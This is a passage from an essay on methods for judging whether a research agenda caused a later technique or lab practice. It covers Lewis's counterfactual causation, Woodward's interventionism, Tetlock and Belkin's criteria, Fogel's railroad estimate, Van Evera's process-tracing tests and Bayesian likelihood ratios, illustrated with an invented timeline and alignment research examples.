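# Process tracing and historical counterfactuals as methods for attributing research outcomes

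## What it means to say that a research agenda caused a later technique

Process tracing and historical counterfactuals are methods for judging what caused a particular outcome. A historian who uses process tracing tests rival explanations of the outcome against the traces each would have left, such as letters, drafts, dates and budgets. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Historians apply both methods to wars and revolutions, but they suit scientific results just as well. For example, when a funder has supported a group for ten years and a useful technique appears somewhere, people may want to know whether the funding contributed to it.

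This question is now debated in alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. A research agenda is a programme of work with stated problems and methods that identifiable people pursue over several years. A technique is a procedure that people other than its inventors can use to build, train or test a system. A lab practice is something an AI company does routinely, such as a training step or a test before release. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique that trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, and people in the field dispute how much of the credit belongs to alignment research. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A system card is a document that an AI company publishes when it releases a model, describing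 the model's tests and safeguards.

### Four claims behind one sentence

Someone who says that research agenda A caused technique T may mean one of several things. A necessity claim is that T would never have been developed without A. A hastening claim is that A made T arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. A form claim is that T would have been developed anyway, but would have looked different without A. An adoption claim is that A led labs to use T once it existed.

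An invented case shows how far apart the answers can be.

- January 2014: a university group starts an agenda on having one model check another model's answers.
- December 2015: the group presents early results at a workshop. A machine-translation group elsewhere, which has been building a checker for its own reasons, hears the talk and shelves its project. Had it carried on, it would have had a working version in May 2017.
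- March 2016: the university group publishes the technique. Its checker writes out objections in sentences. The translation group's design returned a single number.
- June 2019: a large customer of an AI lab complains about wrong answers and demands a check.
- September 2019: the lab switches the checker on for every model it sells.

The necessity claim is false, because the translation group would have developed the technique anyway. The hastening claim is true, because the agenda brought the technique forward by fourteen months. The form claim is true of the written objections but false of the two-model arrangement, which both groups came up with. The adoption claim is false, because the lab acted when the customer complained, and by June 2019 a usable checker would have existed with or without the university group. The fourteen-month lead made no difference to adoption because it fell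 within a period of more than two years when nobody at the lab wanted a checker.

If one entry were different, and a member of the university group had joined the lab in 2018 and persuaded it to switch the checker on in January 2019, the agenda would have brought adoption forward by eight months. The answers on necessity, hastening and form would not change.

### Dependence, and the backups that hide it

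The usual starting point for making such claims precise is the philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which describes a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. If events c and e both occurred, e depends causally on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. Lewis evaluates this condition by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone. The condition holds when some world that lacks both c and e resembles ours more closely than any world that lacks c but contains e.

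The closest world without c normally matches the actual past until just before c, then diverges. A historian who asks what would have followed if the March 2016 paper had not appeared should therefore not infer that the group must have collapsed in 2014 and count everything the collapse would have changed.

Lewis's notion of a cause is also deliberately broad. He declined to say what justifies calling one cause "the" cause, and on his definition the firm that made the university group's computers may well be among the causes of the technique too. Showing that an agenda was a cause is therefore fairly easy, and it does not establish how much credit the agenda deserves.

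Backups pose a bigger problem. In the standard case, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, while the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. Her shot caused the dictator's death, yet he would have died without it. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces the effect while a backup stands ready to produce it. The translation group in the invented timeline is a backup of this sort, so a historian who relied on simple dependence would have to conclude that the university group did not cause the technique it invented.

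Lewis's remedy was to say that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. The bullet's flight depends on the assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet because her partner has already stood down by then. No such chain connects the partner to the death. The remedy applies only roughly to research, because a group that has shelved a project can resume it, while an assassin who has let the moment pass cannot get it back. The technique therefore never depends on the leading group as completely as the death depends on the bullet.

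Chains of dependence do not help when the backup process runs to completion. In another stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. At every point between Suzy's throw and the crash, the bottle would still break without her rock, because Billy's is on its way. The research equivalent is a translation group that never hears the workshop talk and publishes in May 2017, when its audience has had the technique for over a year.

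In overdetermination, several causes are each enough for the outcome, and nothing makes one of them the real cause and another a backup. This would be such a case if both groups had published in the same week and the lab's engineers had read both papers. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about what to say of them. A historian of science can't ignore them, because two people often arrive at the same result.

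Lewis later changed the theory in a way that suits research history better. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) took up L. A. Paul's proposal that an event counts as a cause if, without it, the effect would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. He then widened the test to cover any difference in whether, when or how the effect occurs. These three differences correspond roughly to the necessity, hastening and form claims, and the adoption claim applies the same test to the lab practice instead of the technique. Lewis's own example is the hanging of Ned Kelly, which killed him even though he would have died eventually anyway. Likewise, a research agenda may have caused a technique that was bound to appear eventually.

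The wider test counts a great many things as causes. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, so the planet also makes a difference to how the bottle breaks. Lewis replies that people may ignore negligible differences, and that Suzy often has much more influence than Billy. Saying that a research agenda hastened a technique is therefore nearly uninformative without an estimate of how much, since even a workshop organiser who gave the university group an earlier slot may have hastened it by a day.

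It is also hard to say whether delaying an event counts as causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jonathan Bennett in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Lewis wanted to count the rain among the causes of the fire; Bennett thought that common sense would allow only that it caused the delay. A research agenda can likewise delay a technique. Because of the December 2015 talk, the translation group was no longer competing to develop the technique, and if the university group had then lost its funding, the agenda's main effect would have been to postpone it.

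### Changing one thing

James Woodward, another philosopher, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl approach causation through intervention, asking what would change if someone altered one factor and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out this view. Woodward's conditions for such an intervention can be applied to the invented case. The intervention must determine whether the agenda exists, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. It must not affect the technique by any route other than the agenda, as it would if the university closed the group and gave its computers to the translation team. It must not result from something that affects the technique separately, such as a slump in AI funding that reduces both groups' budgets. It must also leave the technique's other causes unchanged.

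The effect is then a difference between two settings under the same background circumstances. If D stands for the date on which the technique arrives, and K for everything else about the world in 2014,

effect of the agenda = D(no agenda, K) − D(agenda, K) = May 2017 − March 2016 = 14 months.

The translation group is part of the background conditions K. The same agenda would have had a larger effect under a different K in which nobody else was working on checkers.

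Intervention can also handle backups by holding them fixed. Let A = 1 if the university agenda runs and B = 1 if the translation group starts its project. Let R = 1 if the translation group finishes, which requires that it started and that the university group did not finish first, so R = (B and not A). Let T = 1 if the technique exists, which requires that at least one group delivers it, so T = (A or R). In the actual history, A and B are both 1, so R is 0 and T is 1. If we set A to 0 and let everything else respond, R becomes 1 and T stays at 1. If we set A to 0 but hold R at its actual value of 0, T drops to 0. If we instead set B to 0 and leave A at 1, T stays at 1. So the university group, not the translation group, produced the technique.

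Both calculations are legitimate, but disputes about credit often confuse them. Holding the backup fixed shows who did the work, which is what a prize committee cares about. Letting the backup respond shows how much difference the work made, which is mostly what a funder should care about when choosing the next grant. Where a reserve gene complex takes over when the main one fails, geneticists can experimentally hold the reserve inactive and then vary the main one, whereas historians have to work out the equivalent case by reasoning.

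### What exactly gets removed

Every figure so far came from removing the whole university group in January 2014. Removing less gives a shorter delay. If the only change is that reviewers reject the March 2016 paper, the group still has its results and resubmits, and the paper comes out in, say, July, a delay of four months. If the group is removed in January 2016, a month after the talk, the translation team has to reassemble engineers it has already moved to other work, which might delay the technique by twenty-one months, to December 2017. If everyone working on automatic checking is removed, including the translation team, no one in the timeline is left to do that work, and the delay could be five years or permanent.

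Each of these describes what would have happened without the agenda. Someone who wants the agenda to look important will be tempted to remove the community from the counterfactual, and a sceptic will be tempted to remove only a single paper.

Real cases add another difficulty, because an analyst who imagines a cause away must also decide what would have replaced it. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024) discusses the 1919 eclipse expedition, on which Arthur Eddington observed the bending of starlight that Einstein's theory of gravity predicted. Eddington was a Quaker who hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War, and this gave him an unusual motive for promoting a theory from Berlin. If he had not been a Quaker, the observation might still have happened in 1919. Virmajoki points out that this depends on whether the imagined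 Eddington holds some other religious belief or has lost his faith in humanity. It also depends on whether somebody else would have gone.

The blog essay *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* compares removing an event from history without saying what replaces it to running a "metaphysical vacuum cleaner" over the past and waiting to see what rushes in. The remedy is to specify the replacement, which in the invented case means deciding what the university researchers do from 2014 onwards. They might use the same grant to work on another problem, or take jobs at the AI lab, where they might build a checker anyway.

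Virmajoki thinks that philosophers have spent too much effort on the change that starts a counterfactual and too little on how anyone could track what follows from it. This seems fair. Lewis's account has the altered world unfold according to the laws of nature, which doesn't help someone work out what a translation team would have done in 2016, because that requires evidence about the team.

### From idea to routine practice

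An idea from a research agenda becomes routine practice in a lab in five stages. Someone has the idea, a group writes it up in a paper that others can use, a lab tries it in an experiment on its own models, the lab builds it into a product, and eventually the lab uses it for every new model without anyone having to argue for it again. A claim that the agenda caused the practice needs evidence for each of the four links between these stages. A historian who is 80 per cent sure of each link, with independent doubts, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴). Ideas can also skip stages, as when a lab hires the inventor and never reads the paper, and the evidence then has to cover the route the idea actually took.

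Even if all four links hold, the agenda may not have caused the technique. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined someone throwing potassium salts into a fire. The salts turn the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. Each step is causal, but it sounds wrong to say that the salts caused the blaze, since a yellow flame would have done the same. The invented timeline has the same problem. The agenda is the reason the checker returned written sentences, and the checker satisfied the customer, but one that returned a number would have done so too. The evidence for every link has to concern the same feature of the technique.

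Each link between a research agenda and a later technique leaves a different kind of record. In process tracing, researchers weigh these records by comparing how probable each one is under the favoured explanation and under a rival.

| Kind of evidence | Link it can reach |
|---|---|
| Citations and acknowledgments | Idea to paper; paper to experiment, if the lab publishes |
| Spread of technical terms | Idea to paper; paper to experiment |
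| Patents and product records | Paper to experiment; experiment to product |
| Interviews, surveys and oral histories | Any link that a witness saw, as far as memory holds |
| Histories by participants | Mostly idea to paper and paper to experiment |
| Researchers who change employers | Paper to experiment, or idea straight to experiment |
| Repeated discovery | Idea to paper: whether a backup stood ready |
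| Natural experiments | Paper to later papers and patents, as an average over many cases |
| System cards and other release documents | Experiment to product; product to routine practice |

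## Rules for imagining a changed past

The calculations for the university group and the translation team were easy because the example gave the date on which the translation team would have finished. No archive holds a date like that, so historians have to work out what the rival team would have done. Two historians may reach different answers, and both may be guessing. Scholars have spent more than a century trying to separate careful answers to "what if" questions from guesses.

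In an influential early essay on what he called objective possibility, written in the early 1900s, the sociologist Max Weber proposed a way to judge whether an event mattered. The historian imagines the event away and asks what people would then most probably have done, given general knowledge of how people behave. One of his examples was the two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848, shortly before street fighting began. If the city was so tense that almost any incident would have started the fighting, the shots explain very little about the revolution. Weber called a factor an "adequate cause" if it would tend to produce the outcome under many variations in the circumstances, as the tension in Berlin would have in that case.

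*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why people who study single cases can't avoid counterfactual reasoning. Anyone who claims that x caused y is also claiming something about what happens without x. A researcher with hundreds of cases can look at the ones that lack x, but a researcher with one case, as in nearly all claims about research agendas, has to find more cases or imagine one. Large samples don't remove the problem either. Richard Ned Lebow's *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) reports Fearon's point that a statistical comparison is fair only if no cause left out of the analysis varies along with x. To rule that out, a researcher must ask what would have happened had the omitted causes been different.

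### Six tests and an air strike on Cuba

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). In October 1962, President Kennedy responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Lebow criticizes a claim that illustrates how the criteria work, that Richard Nixon would have bombed the missile sites instead if he had won the 1960 election.

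Tetlock and Belkin's first rule is that the historian should state clearly what changes, what follows, and what connects the two. The Nixon claim is clear on all three. The change is that Nixon wins in 1960, the outcome is an air strike in October 1962, and the connecting argument is that Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Robert McNamara as secretary of defense to urge restraint. "If America had been tougher" would fail because nobody could say what it rules out.

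Their next criterion, logical consistency or cotenability, requires the starting change to fit with everything else the argument holds fixed. The Nixon claim fails this test because the hawkishness that is supposed to lead to the air strike could also have kept the missiles out of Cuba. In April 1961, eighteen months before the missile crisis, a force of Cuban exiles with American backing landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Kennedy let the invasion collapse. A president hawkish enough to bomb the missiles might well have sent American troops to rescue the invasion. If those troops had overthrown Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

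Under the rule of historical consistency, or minimal rewrite, a counterfactual should change as little of the known past as possible. According to Lebow, Weber's reason was that people's behaviour becomes harder to predict the more a historian changes their values, goals and circumstances. Imagining that Nixon won the 1960 election requires little rewriting of the election itself, because he lost by a very narrow margin. It requires much more rewriting of what followed. Nixon would have appointed a different secretary of defense, who would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs, and so on down the ranks for almost two years before the Cuban missile crisis.

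A historian who wants to know how far the blockade depended on who was president could change a later event. Suppose Kennedy had died in September 1962 and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson had taken over. Castro is still in power, the missiles are on their way, and McNamara is still at the Pentagon. Johnson also sat in on many of the real meetings, so there are records of what he said there. This change leaves the question about Nixon unanswered, but the historian has evidence for studying what Johnson would have done.

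Theoretical consistency requires the connecting argument to agree with established theory, and statistical consistency requires it to agree with established statistical regularities. Neither rule helps much with the Cuban missile crisis, because scholars of international relations disagree about how much a leader's temperament matters in a crisis, and nobody has a useful base rate for air strikes on a nuclear power's missiles.

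The remaining criterion, projectability, is that a counterfactual should have implications that can be checked against new evidence. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles had Kennedy shown more resolve earlier. If they were right, Soviet records ought to show Khrushchev doubting Kennedy's resolve. Lebow reports that evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era instead suggested that Khrushchev feared Kennedy was about to invade Cuba, and that he shipped the missiles secretly because he expected the American navy to stop them otherwise. This evidence removed much of the support for the officials' claim.

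### Why small changes are easier to judge

The philosopher Adrian Currie notes that people apply the minimal-rewrite rule in two ways. Some limit the size of the starting change, and others limit the distance from that change to the outcome. His example is Ada Lovelace, whose 1842 account of Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine included what many regard as the first computer program. Her mother had her taught mathematics to counteract the influence of her father, the poet Byron. If her mother had chosen another subject, Lovelace might never have written the account. Both the change and the distance are small in this case. By contrast, a comic in which Lovelace survives her cancer, Babbage builds the machine and the two fight crime requires several changes and different physical laws.

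Currie defends the rule by arguing that facts about the actual past constrain nearby alternatives much more than remote ones. A historian can check which other subjects a girl of Lovelace's class might have studied, and whether her mother made the decision. The philosopher Helen Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, adds that some parts of the past are "modular", meaning that one factor can vary without disturbing many others. She suggests that outcomes that take a lot of rewriting to change usually have many connections to other events, and that historians who keep to small rewrites therefore tend to keep to the modular parts. She offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case, which seems right, because the Nixon example starts with a tiny change in a highly connected system.

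### America without railroads

Robert Fogel, an economic historian, ignored the minimal-rewrite rule entirely in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which is still the best-known attempt to put a number on a counterfactual. Many historians had called railroads indispensable to American growth. Fogel estimated what he called their social saving in 1890:

social saving = cost of moving 1890's farm goods without railroads − cost of moving the same goods with them

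For long hauls between regions, rivers, canals, the Great Lakes and coastal shipping already provided most of the alternative. Water freight was cheaper per mile than rail, so comparing rates alone would have made the railroads look like the worse choice. Fogel therefore added the costs that the rates left out, including wagon trips to and from the water, transfers between vessels, lost cargo, public spending on waterways, and the extra stocks merchants would have needed because boats were slow and northern waterways froze in winter. The social saving on long hauls came to about $73 million, or 0.6 per cent of a gross national product of roughly $12 billion.

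Short hauls from farm to local market cost more to replace because wagon transport was expensive. Fogel reasoned that farmers too far from navigable water would have stopped growing crops for sale, and he counted the lost value of their land. This brought the total for agriculture to about 2.7 per cent of gross national product. When he added some 5,000 miles of canals that engineers of the time could have built, along with better country roads, the total fell below 2 per cent. At growth of 4 per cent a year, a loss of 2.7 per cent equals about eight months of growth. Fogel turned the claim that railroads were necessary into an estimate of how much they sped up growth.

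Critics objected that Fogel's estimate left out passengers and all freight except farm goods, and that water rates might have risen if all farm goods had gone by boat. Paul David (1969), in *Transport Innovation and Economic Growth*, argued that Fogel had neglected economies of scale, since cheap transport allows other industries to grow and lower their own costs. Fogel had also suggested that without railroads people would have had a strong incentive to develop the internal combustion engine sooner. According to Lebow, the philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would almost certainly have built railroads too, which is a failure of cotenability. In Zhao's account, Elster also doubted that America could have gone without a railroad economy, because something equivalent would have taken the railroads' place.

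Elster's objection damages the remark about engines much more than it damages the social saving calculation, which compares two ways of moving the same goods in the same year and so doesn't depend on whether anyone invents the car early. The economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tested the calculation in *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach* (2016), using county data and a model of trade between counties. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, for an annual loss of a little over 3 per cent of gross national product. Fogel's total was therefore about the right size for agriculture, but Donaldson and Hornbeck found that the canals he proposed would have made up only a small part of the loss.

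For a research result, the same question is how much worse the next-best method was and what it would have cost to use it instead. Fogel could answer it because shippers had paid for both methods of transport and records of the prices survived. A lab that settles on one training method rarely finishes a serious version of the alternative, so the data for this comparison is usually missing.

### How strict the rules should be

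Lebow thinks most of the proposed criteria are too strict to use. One requires counterfactuals to follow from established theory, and he thinks international relations has none. The most believable small changes, such as an illness or a wrong turning, fall outside any theory of politics. He also rejects Fearon's later proposal to consider only changes that would bring about the intended outcome and little else, because a change powerful enough to test a theory will nearly always have several effects.

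Lebow instead matches the rules to the purpose of the counterfactual. A "plausible-world" counterfactual starts from something that could easily have happened. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of his assassin in Sarajevo in 1914 because the procession had taken a wrong turning, and a driver who kept to the route would have saved him. A "miracle-world" counterfactual starts from something that could not have happened unless much else in history had also been different. Examples are Fogel's America without railroads and John Mueller's Cold War without nuclear weapons, which would have required physics to develop very differently. Lebow values miracle-world counterfactuals for exposing assumptions and does not require them to be realistic.

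For plausible changes, he keeps the criteria of clarity, cotenability and minimal rewriting, weakens the one about theory, and adds some of his own. One of these is to ask whether later events would have returned history to its old course. Geoffrey Parker and Colin Martin argue that the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588, but that England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule under Philip II's feeble successor. Another is to say whether the claim is that one particular alternative would have happened or only that events would have gone differently. The claim that alignment research would have looked different without some agenda is much easier to defend than the claim that it would have lacked a particular technique.

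Lebow concedes that his criteria can only rule out poor counterfactuals and can't validate good ones. That is enough for a historian who wants to open up discussion in a seminar, but not for a funder who wants to know how many months sooner a result arrived because of a grant.

The historian Richard Evans is far more hostile. In *Altered Pasts* (2013) he argued that much counterfactual history is wishful thinking by writers who regret how things turned out and imagine the past they would have preferred. He had in mind claims like Niall Ferguson's suggestion that Europe might have come to resemble the European Union if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914. Lebow also attacks this suggestion. It requires Germany to beat France and Russia, organise the continent to its neighbours' benefit, want no further wars or colonies, and grow liberal, and Ferguson gives no argument for this chain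 of events.

Ferguson proposed considering only alternatives that people at the time wrote down, as a safeguard against free invention. This rule would work poorly for the history of research. Virmajoki observes that few people in the late nineteenth century thought a fundamental change in physics was plausible, yet one occurred.

Virmajoki's own answer to the sceptics uses Woodward's notion of an intervention. A historian who asks what would have followed without Eddington's 1919 observation can suppose that clouds covered the sun, whether or not clouds were likely. On this view, the demand for a plausible starting change confuses the effect of the missing observation with the effect of whatever would most probably have prevented it. The most probable cause might have been a cancelled expedition, for example, which would have had other effects too.

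Evans thinks that chance events make it hopeless to trace the consequences of a changed past. Virmajoki replies that anyone who believes chance events changed the course of history is already making counterfactual claims. This is a good reply to someone who calls all counterfactuals meaningless, but it doesn't show that a historian can trace the consequences of a particular change over ten years. The minimal-rewrite rule still helps with that problem, because a small, late change has fewer consequences to trace.

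### What experts accept as a near miss

Rules help only if people apply them equally to conclusions they like and dislike. Tetlock tested this on professional observers of world politics in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense* (1998). In one study, the experts tended to reject near misses that would have sent history down another path when these undermined their preferred theory of the past. In another, experts whose forecasts had failed welcomed near misses, because these allowed them to say that the predicted outcome had almost happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who scored high on a measure of liking closure and simplicity.

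Tetlock and Lebow then ran experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, published as *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked foreign-policy experts when some peaceful ending became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. Logically these are the same point, but Lebow reports that the experts saw substantially more contingency when asked about violent endings, even though the two questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire.

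Another experiment had three groups of experts. The first only judged how inevitable the outcome of the crisis was. The second also saw three junctures at which the crisis might have gone differently, and the third saw the same junctures with an argument for the plausibility of each. The more of this material the experts received, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be. The experts most attached to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals, and the most likely to think up later events that would have returned history to its actual course.

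Lebow takes the three-group result as good news, because people who know how a story ended usually forget how uncertain it once looked. The result is also a little worrying, because detail makes a story more believable whether or not the story is any good. Lebow cites a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people who read possible life histories of patients after therapy judged those histories more likely, and still did so after learning that they were hypothetical. The experiments can't show which group of experts was closest to the truth about Cuba, since nobody knows how contingent the crisis was.

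Disputes about AI research are prone to the same problem. Someone who thinks more computing power eventually brings every useful technique will easily think of substitutes for any particular agenda, while someone who spent years on that agenda will easily remember when it nearly failed. A sensible precaution is to ask both of them when the technique became inevitable and when the last alternative stopped being viable, and to compare the dates.

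### Deleting a paper, a collaboration or the money

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a useful case for these rules because people credit it with making alignment respectable among machine-learning researchers. The paper, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, describes five practical problems: systems that cause damaging side effects, systems that exploit flaws in how their designers score them, oversight of tasks that people cannot practically check often, safe exploration, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. As in the invented timeline, the effect a historian attributes to the paper depends on how much else they remove along with it.

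The smallest change to the past is to delete the paper. Suppose the six authors fall behind in the spring of 2016 and abandon the draft. They keep the same jobs, opinions and friends, and the earlier literature on each problem remains. The field loses a convenient list, a set of names for the problems, and the signal sent by Google and OpenAI researchers publishing together. Some of this would probably have reappeared within a year or two, in talks or in separate papers by the same people. The deletion is easy to specify and cotenable with nearly everything else, and it answers a narrow question about how much one publication mattered.

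Deleting the collaboration requires more explanation. Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google, Schulman was at OpenAI, Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano was at Berkeley, so a historian has to say what kept them apart. One possibility is that Amodei stays at the Chinese company Baidu, where he worked before Google. This changes only one job decision, but it would affect much more than the paper. Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI a year later, and published early work together on training models from human preferences. A historian who removes their working relationship cannot leave the 2017 research as it was and call the difference the effect of the 2016 paper. Deleting the collaboration is better suited to questions about people, such as whether it was worth bringing them together.

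Removing the field's funding from history would take something close to a miracle. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. Google also paid three of the paper's six authors and OpenAI paid a fourth, so imagining no money for this work requires a reason why both companies lost interest, and that reason would have changed a great deal else in AI.

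Of the three, only the funding deletion bears on a funder's decision, and it must first be narrowed to what that funder controlled. The funder chose only whether to make a particular grant on a particular date, when other funders could have stepped in and its own money could have gone elsewhere. Suppose that refusing the grant would have made the paper 30 percentage points less likely to exist, and that the paper's absence would have delayed some later technique by four months. The grant then hastened the technique by an expected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months through the paper, plus any effect it had by other routes, such as paying for a student who went on to do something else. The minimal deletion gives the four months, but estimating the 30 points requires working out what the researchers and the other funders would have done after a refusal.

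## Process tracing, or testing rival explanations within a single case

To estimate what would have happened if a funder had refused a grant, a historian first has to know what the grant did. The researchers may have started the paper because the money arrived, or they may already have had a draft and spent the money on something else. Process tracing can help determine which happened.

In process tracing, the researcher first states the outcome, then writes each rival explanation as a chain of steps, lists the traces that each step should have left, and finally searches for those traces and scores them.

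### From an outcome to a list of traces

The outcome has to be defined narrowly. "The lab adopted the checker" could refer to a trial by two engineers, one product or every model the lab sells, and the lab may have had a different reason for each. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a good narrative or a dated timeline, because a researcher who can't describe the situation at each moment can't explain how it changed. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that a researcher who claims that X caused Y in a particular case has to establish that X happened, that Y happened afterwards, and that X was a cause of Y. Even the first two points need evidence. For example, a historian who credits an agenda with a lab's decision in 2018 has to show that the agenda's idea existed by then.

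Writing an explanation as a chain of steps makes the weak ones easier to see. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) uses a dispute over the 2000 US presidential election as an exercise. News organisations wrongly called Florida for Al Gore before the polls had closed in the Panhandle, the part of the state on Central Time. John Lott argued from a regression analysis that the call discouraged George W. Bush's supporters from voting and lost him at least 10,000 votes. For this to be true, at least 10,000 Bush supporters must have been planning to vote in the final minutes, heard the call in time, and stayed at home because of it. The number can only shrink at each step. Henry Brady traced the process and concluded that the call had virtually no effect on Bush's vote.

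Another of Collier's exercises has a longer chain. Vesla Weaver studied why American crime policy became harsher in the 1960s, with new mandatory minimum sentences and provisions for trying juveniles as adults, at a time when civil rights and the rights of defendants were expanding. Her explanation, which she calls "frontlash", is that a conservative coalition turned to crime after losing on other issues. Collier divides this into points to check:

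- The coalition loses earlier policy battles.
- It decides to move the conflict to a new area.
- It draws up a crime agenda in advance.
- Crime and riots attract attention.
- Concern about them extends to the civil rights movement.
- Public opinion plays its part.
- The coalition pursues the issue strategically.
- Crime becomes a racial issue.

Each point should have left traces. If the coalition drew up its agenda in advance, there should be bills and speeches about crime, dated before the riots, from the politicians who had lost the earlier battles. If rising crime drove the change instead, the proposals should follow the crime figures and come from politicians with varied records on civil rights.

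Wang (2026) uses Weaver's study to show that an outcome's features can also help judge what caused it. The written objections in the invented timeline are such a feature, since they point to the university group rather than the translation group.

A researcher should list the expected traces before searching, because almost any document can look like support for a favoured explanation after the fact. The experts in Tetlock's studies made a similar mistake when they welcomed near misses after their own forecasts had failed. Probability theory doesn't require the list to come first, because the order in which a researcher considers the evidence makes no difference to the correct conclusion, as Fairfield and Charman (2017) point out in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. An unexpected document can therefore still count as evidence if the researcher asks how probable it is under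 every rival explanation.

### Four tests and the probabilities behind them

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera divided the tests that researchers apply to such traces into four kinds. Collier's table arranges them by whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation and whether it is sufficient. Collier illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with a shattered skull.

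Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," the horse trainer Straker had a bill in his pocket for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, which suggests money trouble and a motive for fixing the race but proves neither.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing does not prove it. Fitzroy Simpson, the main suspect, carried a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon, so he remains a suspect, but many innocent people also carry heavy sticks.

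Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm a hypothesis but not necessary. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night, so the plot must have started there. If the supper had been plain, someone in the household could still have been responsible.

Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. Collier cites the political scientist Andrew Bennett's remark that single tests this strong are rare in social science, so researchers may have to combine several weaker ones. Holmes, for example, clears Simpson and rules out suicide, which leaves the horse, which had kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

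This kind of elimination can identify the culprit only if he is on the list of suspects. Collier also warns against treating his categories rigidly. Simpson's timidity, for example, makes him fail a hoop test if we assume that a timid man could never have struck such a blow, but it is only a straw in the wind if we think a timid man merely unlikely to have done so.

These readings differ because each test depends on two probabilities, that of finding the trace if the explanation is true and that of finding it if a rival is true. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far finding the trace should shift the odds between the two explanations. If the trace is missing, the same calculation uses the probabilities of not finding it. The numbers below are illustrative.

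| Test | Probability of the trace if the explanation is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio if the trace is there | Ratio if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Mahoney's main contribution is to argue that how much support a claim gains from passing a hoop test depends on how hard the test is to pass. Methodologists had usually held that passing adds little support. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women in the Indian state of Kerala have relatively high status. If so, women there should do well on literacy and survival. Women did well on these measures in few Indian states, so Kerala's good figures strongly support the claim. In the table, lowering the hoop test's rival probability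 from 0.50 to 0.10 raises the ratio for passing from 1.9 to 9.5.

Likewise, failing a smoking-gun test matters when the trace is common. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed that people in Kerala ate few calories. But severe undernutrition was comparatively rare in Kerala and common in the rest of India, which is substantial evidence against that hypothesis.

Fairfield and Charman would abandon the four labels, since evidence varies by degree and the labels lead researchers to think in terms of passing and failing. They point out that Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with a trace that had a probability of 0.20 if the hypothesis was true and 0.05 if it was false. Finding that trace only quadruples the odds, which is helpful but far from conclusive. The labels still seem useful for planning a search, as a reminder to look for traces that would be surprising under a rival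 explanation.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule states how to combine a likelihood ratio with what the researcher believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two explanations before the researcher considers the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75 per cent if only those two explanations are possible. With several pieces of evidence, the researcher multiplies the prior odds by each piece's likelihood ratio in turn.

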